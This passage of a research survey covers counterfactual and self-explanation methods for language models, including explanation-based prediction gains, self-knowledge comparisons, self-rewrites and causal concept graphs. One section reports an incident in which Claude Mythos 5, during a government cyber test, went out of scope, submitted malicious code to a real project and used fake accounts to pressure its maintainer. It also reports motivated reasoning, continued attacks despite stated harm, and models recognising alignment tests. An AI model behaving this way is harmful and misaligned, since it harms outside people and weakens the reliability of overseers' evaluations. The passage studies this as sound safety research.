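For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% achieves 9 of the 30 possible percentage points, a gain of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs and 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations therefore contained information about the models' behaviour, but they produced less than half of the possible improvement. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after receiving the explanation.

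The gain measures how useful an explanation is for prediction. Measuring the effect of a particular concept still requires changing that concept alone.

#### A dilemma with the genders swapped

The gains were lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6% on average, compared with 43% for diabetes records. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Both choices spare the women, but the stated principle allows only the first. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

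The example is suggestive, but each model answered each question only once. A model that chose at random would produce this pair of answers a quarter of the time. Asking each version many times would show whether gender or chance was responsible.

Mayne and colleagues measured how much chance affected the results overall for two models. They sampled many answers and calculated the gain for an ideal predictor that always picked the model's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B this gain was 78%, while the model's explanations achieved 36%. For Gemma-3-27B the figures were 91% and 35%. Inconsistent answers therefore account for part of the shortfall, but the explanations account for more.

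#### Do models know more about themselves than others do?

An explanation might help a predictor just because it is sensible, whoever wrote it. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers interpret as evidence of self-knowledge.

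Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether a given edit would change a response. One version of each model learned to predict its own behaviour, and a separate version learned to predict the other model's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The two results are compatible, since training may have taught each model everything the other could report about itself. Either way, any advantage from self-knowledge appears to be small.

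#### Asking a model to edit the text itself

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had each of ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families classify a text, rewrite it with as few changes as possible to reverse its own answer, and then classify the rewrite. They counted the rewrite as a faithful explanation if the answer changed. The texts were film reviews and pairs of sentences for natural language inference.

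Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points, and larger models' edits fell more often on the words that people had marked as evidence.

In one version of the prompt, the model had to name the evidence behind its answer and then edit that evidence. These edits were smaller and agreed better with people's markings, but they reversed the model's answer less often. A reader who judged the explanations by how reasonable they looked would have preferred the less accurate ones.

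A model can pass this test without self-knowledge. If it can turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one, it will reverse the answer of almost any competent classifier, including itself. The experiment did not compare a model's own rewrites with those of another model, which would show whether a model can find the limits of its own judgement better than another model can.

### Why did Mythos 5 attack a real person?

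Edits can also test a proposed explanation for a model's behaviour. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

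Mythos 5 had described its targets as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise, so it may have attacked because it mistook a real person for a simulated one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this hypothesis by editing the model's notes.

During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, or that the attack would affect real people. The model then continued its task, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers tested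 nine different numbers of clarifications, from 0 to 16, and ran 25 continuations for each. In separate runs, they stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the maintainer.

The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. With about four of them, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting those in which it only prepared further steps. With 25 runs, the true rate of continuing could be as low as 89%, but a large effect on behaviour is very unlikely.

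#### What the edit rules out

A lack of information doesn't explain the result. The model's input contained the relevant facts, and the model could draw the right conclusion from them when asked directly.

Another edit shows that Mythos 5 took in its notes while working and could change course. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, only 3 of 25 runs continued the attack. The model responded strongly to this explicit prohibition, even though it had not responded to the facts that should have led it to the same decision.

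Some clarifications changed more than one thing. One stated that the attack would not help the model reach the protected data, which is both a correction and a practical reason to stop. If the attack rate had fallen, it would have been unclear which of the two was responsible. The rate did not fall, so combining them matters little here, unless some clarifications encouraged the attack and others discouraged it.

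#### What it leaves open

An edit to the notes controls what the model reads, but not what it concludes during the task. Mythos 5 may have disbelieved the clarifications. In another experiment, the researchers kept all 16 clarifications in place and asked about the maintainer after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often the model answered that the maintainer was simulated. The evidence did not support this change. Another Claude model, Opus 5, reviewed the results of the attacker's actions and judged that they were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for a link in one run.

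Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion would allow it to finish the task. They listed 15 invalid arguments in the models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was artificial, although many human programmers keep such files. If this interpretation is right, the plan to attack influenced the belief, so correcting the belief would not stop the attack.

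The edited notes also contradicted themselves. They described the maintainer as real and out of scope but still listed further attack steps among the next things to do. Mythos 5 may have followed this plan and discounted the corrections. Removing the plan from the notes would test this explanation.

The edit also cannot rule out that the model suspected a test. A model that believes its whole situation is invented may take a note that someone is real as part of the story. Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of these runs whether the results of its actions were simulated. In a broader evaluation with 100 invented scenarios, it raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in 2% of runs, but it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. Its written reasoning may therefore understate its suspicion.

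How well a model's answers match its actions also depends on the question asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they answered that it would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three of them.

#### Newer models and the suspicion of a test

In the broader evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test, so the researchers cannot tell whether training made them safer or just better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra tried in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

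Suspicion of being tested confounds this comparison between models, and an input edit could help isolate its effect. A researcher could keep the task the same, vary the details that make it look like a test, and measure whether the attack rate changes. At least one version would have to be realistic enough to keep suspicion low, and such scenarios are becoming harder to write with each generation of models.

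### Mapping the concepts a model perceives

The edits so far test concepts that a researcher chose. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) let the model propose the concepts, then built a causal graph of how they might lead to its answer. The graph's arrows run from the text to the concepts the model perceives in it, and from those concepts to the answer, whereas in CausaLM and LIBERTy arrows run from concepts to the text they helped to produce.

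One of their tasks is to diagnose the patients in LIBERTy's disease data. The method has four steps:

1. The model labels a collection of descriptions.
2. It lists concepts that distinguish the labels, such as sensitivity to light, and marks which diagnoses each concept supports in each text.
3. It edits the texts one concept at a time, building chains of edits. For example, "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" becomes "I feel a strong headache since this morning."
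4. An algorithm infers the arrows from the statistical dependence among the concepts and the answer.

The third step supplies combinations of concepts that rarely occur in the original texts. The method keeps an edit only if the target concept changed as intended and no more than one or two others changed with it. If an edit fails, the model receives feedback and tries again, up to five times.

There is no known correct graph, so the researchers tested how well the concepts with arrows into the answer predicted it. For diagnoses by Gemini 2 Flash, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-14B, these concepts predicted the diagnosis with 63% to 67% accuracy, compared with an average of 56% to 61% for other sets of concepts. The three models used similar concepts for the diagnoses but had different graphs, while for film reviews they also used different concepts.

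These results are weak evidence that the arrows are causal. The other sets include many with fewer concepts, which lowers their average, and a concept can predict an answer without influencing it. The method also assumes that the text affects the answer only through the listed concepts, so it would not detect that a model favoured long reviews. The same model also names the concepts, makes the edits and checks them, so a mistake in its account of itself could go unnoticed at every step. A stronger test would compare the effects of editing concepts that have arrows into the answer with the effects of editing concepts that don't, and would use people or another model to check the edits.

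### Following a suggestion through a long answer

Random variation is an especially big problem in long answers, because two responses to the same prompt may have almost no sentences in common. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* solves this by keeping the response fixed. The researchers run one finished response through the model twice, once after the original prompt and once after the edited one, and compare the next-word probabilities at every position.

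One experiment used descriptions of personal conflicts, and the model had to decide whether the author was in the wrong. Adding the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think" lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% in a small version of DeepSeek-R1. A keyword search followed by manual checks found that at least 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses acknowledged the suggestion. Failing to mention the suggestion is not always a fault, since it may not have influenced many of the answers.

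To find where the influence lay, the researchers trained a small network to alter the model's representations halfway through its layers. The goal was for the altered model, given the unedited prompt, to produce the probabilities that the suggestion would have produced. Another part of the network learned the reverse change. In DeepSeek, this closed 47.8% of the gap between the probabilities with and without the suggestion. A network trained to copy the internal values closed only 20.4%, and in Gemma such copying widened the gap, so reproducing a model's internal state more closely did not guarantee a closer match in behaviour.

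The most influential changes were often at spaces, line breaks and punctuation, or at the words of the question, rather than at words that make the argument. The added network might produce the right output in a way the model never would, so the researchers checked these positions with ordinary activation patching. Patching them recovered less than a fifth of the effect, but that was 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random positions recovered.

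Keeping the response fixed also limits what the method measures. A suggestion can change an early sentence, which then changes everything after it. When both runs contain the same early sentences, comparing them at a later word measures only the suggestion's direct effect on that word, not its effect through the earlier sentences it would have changed.
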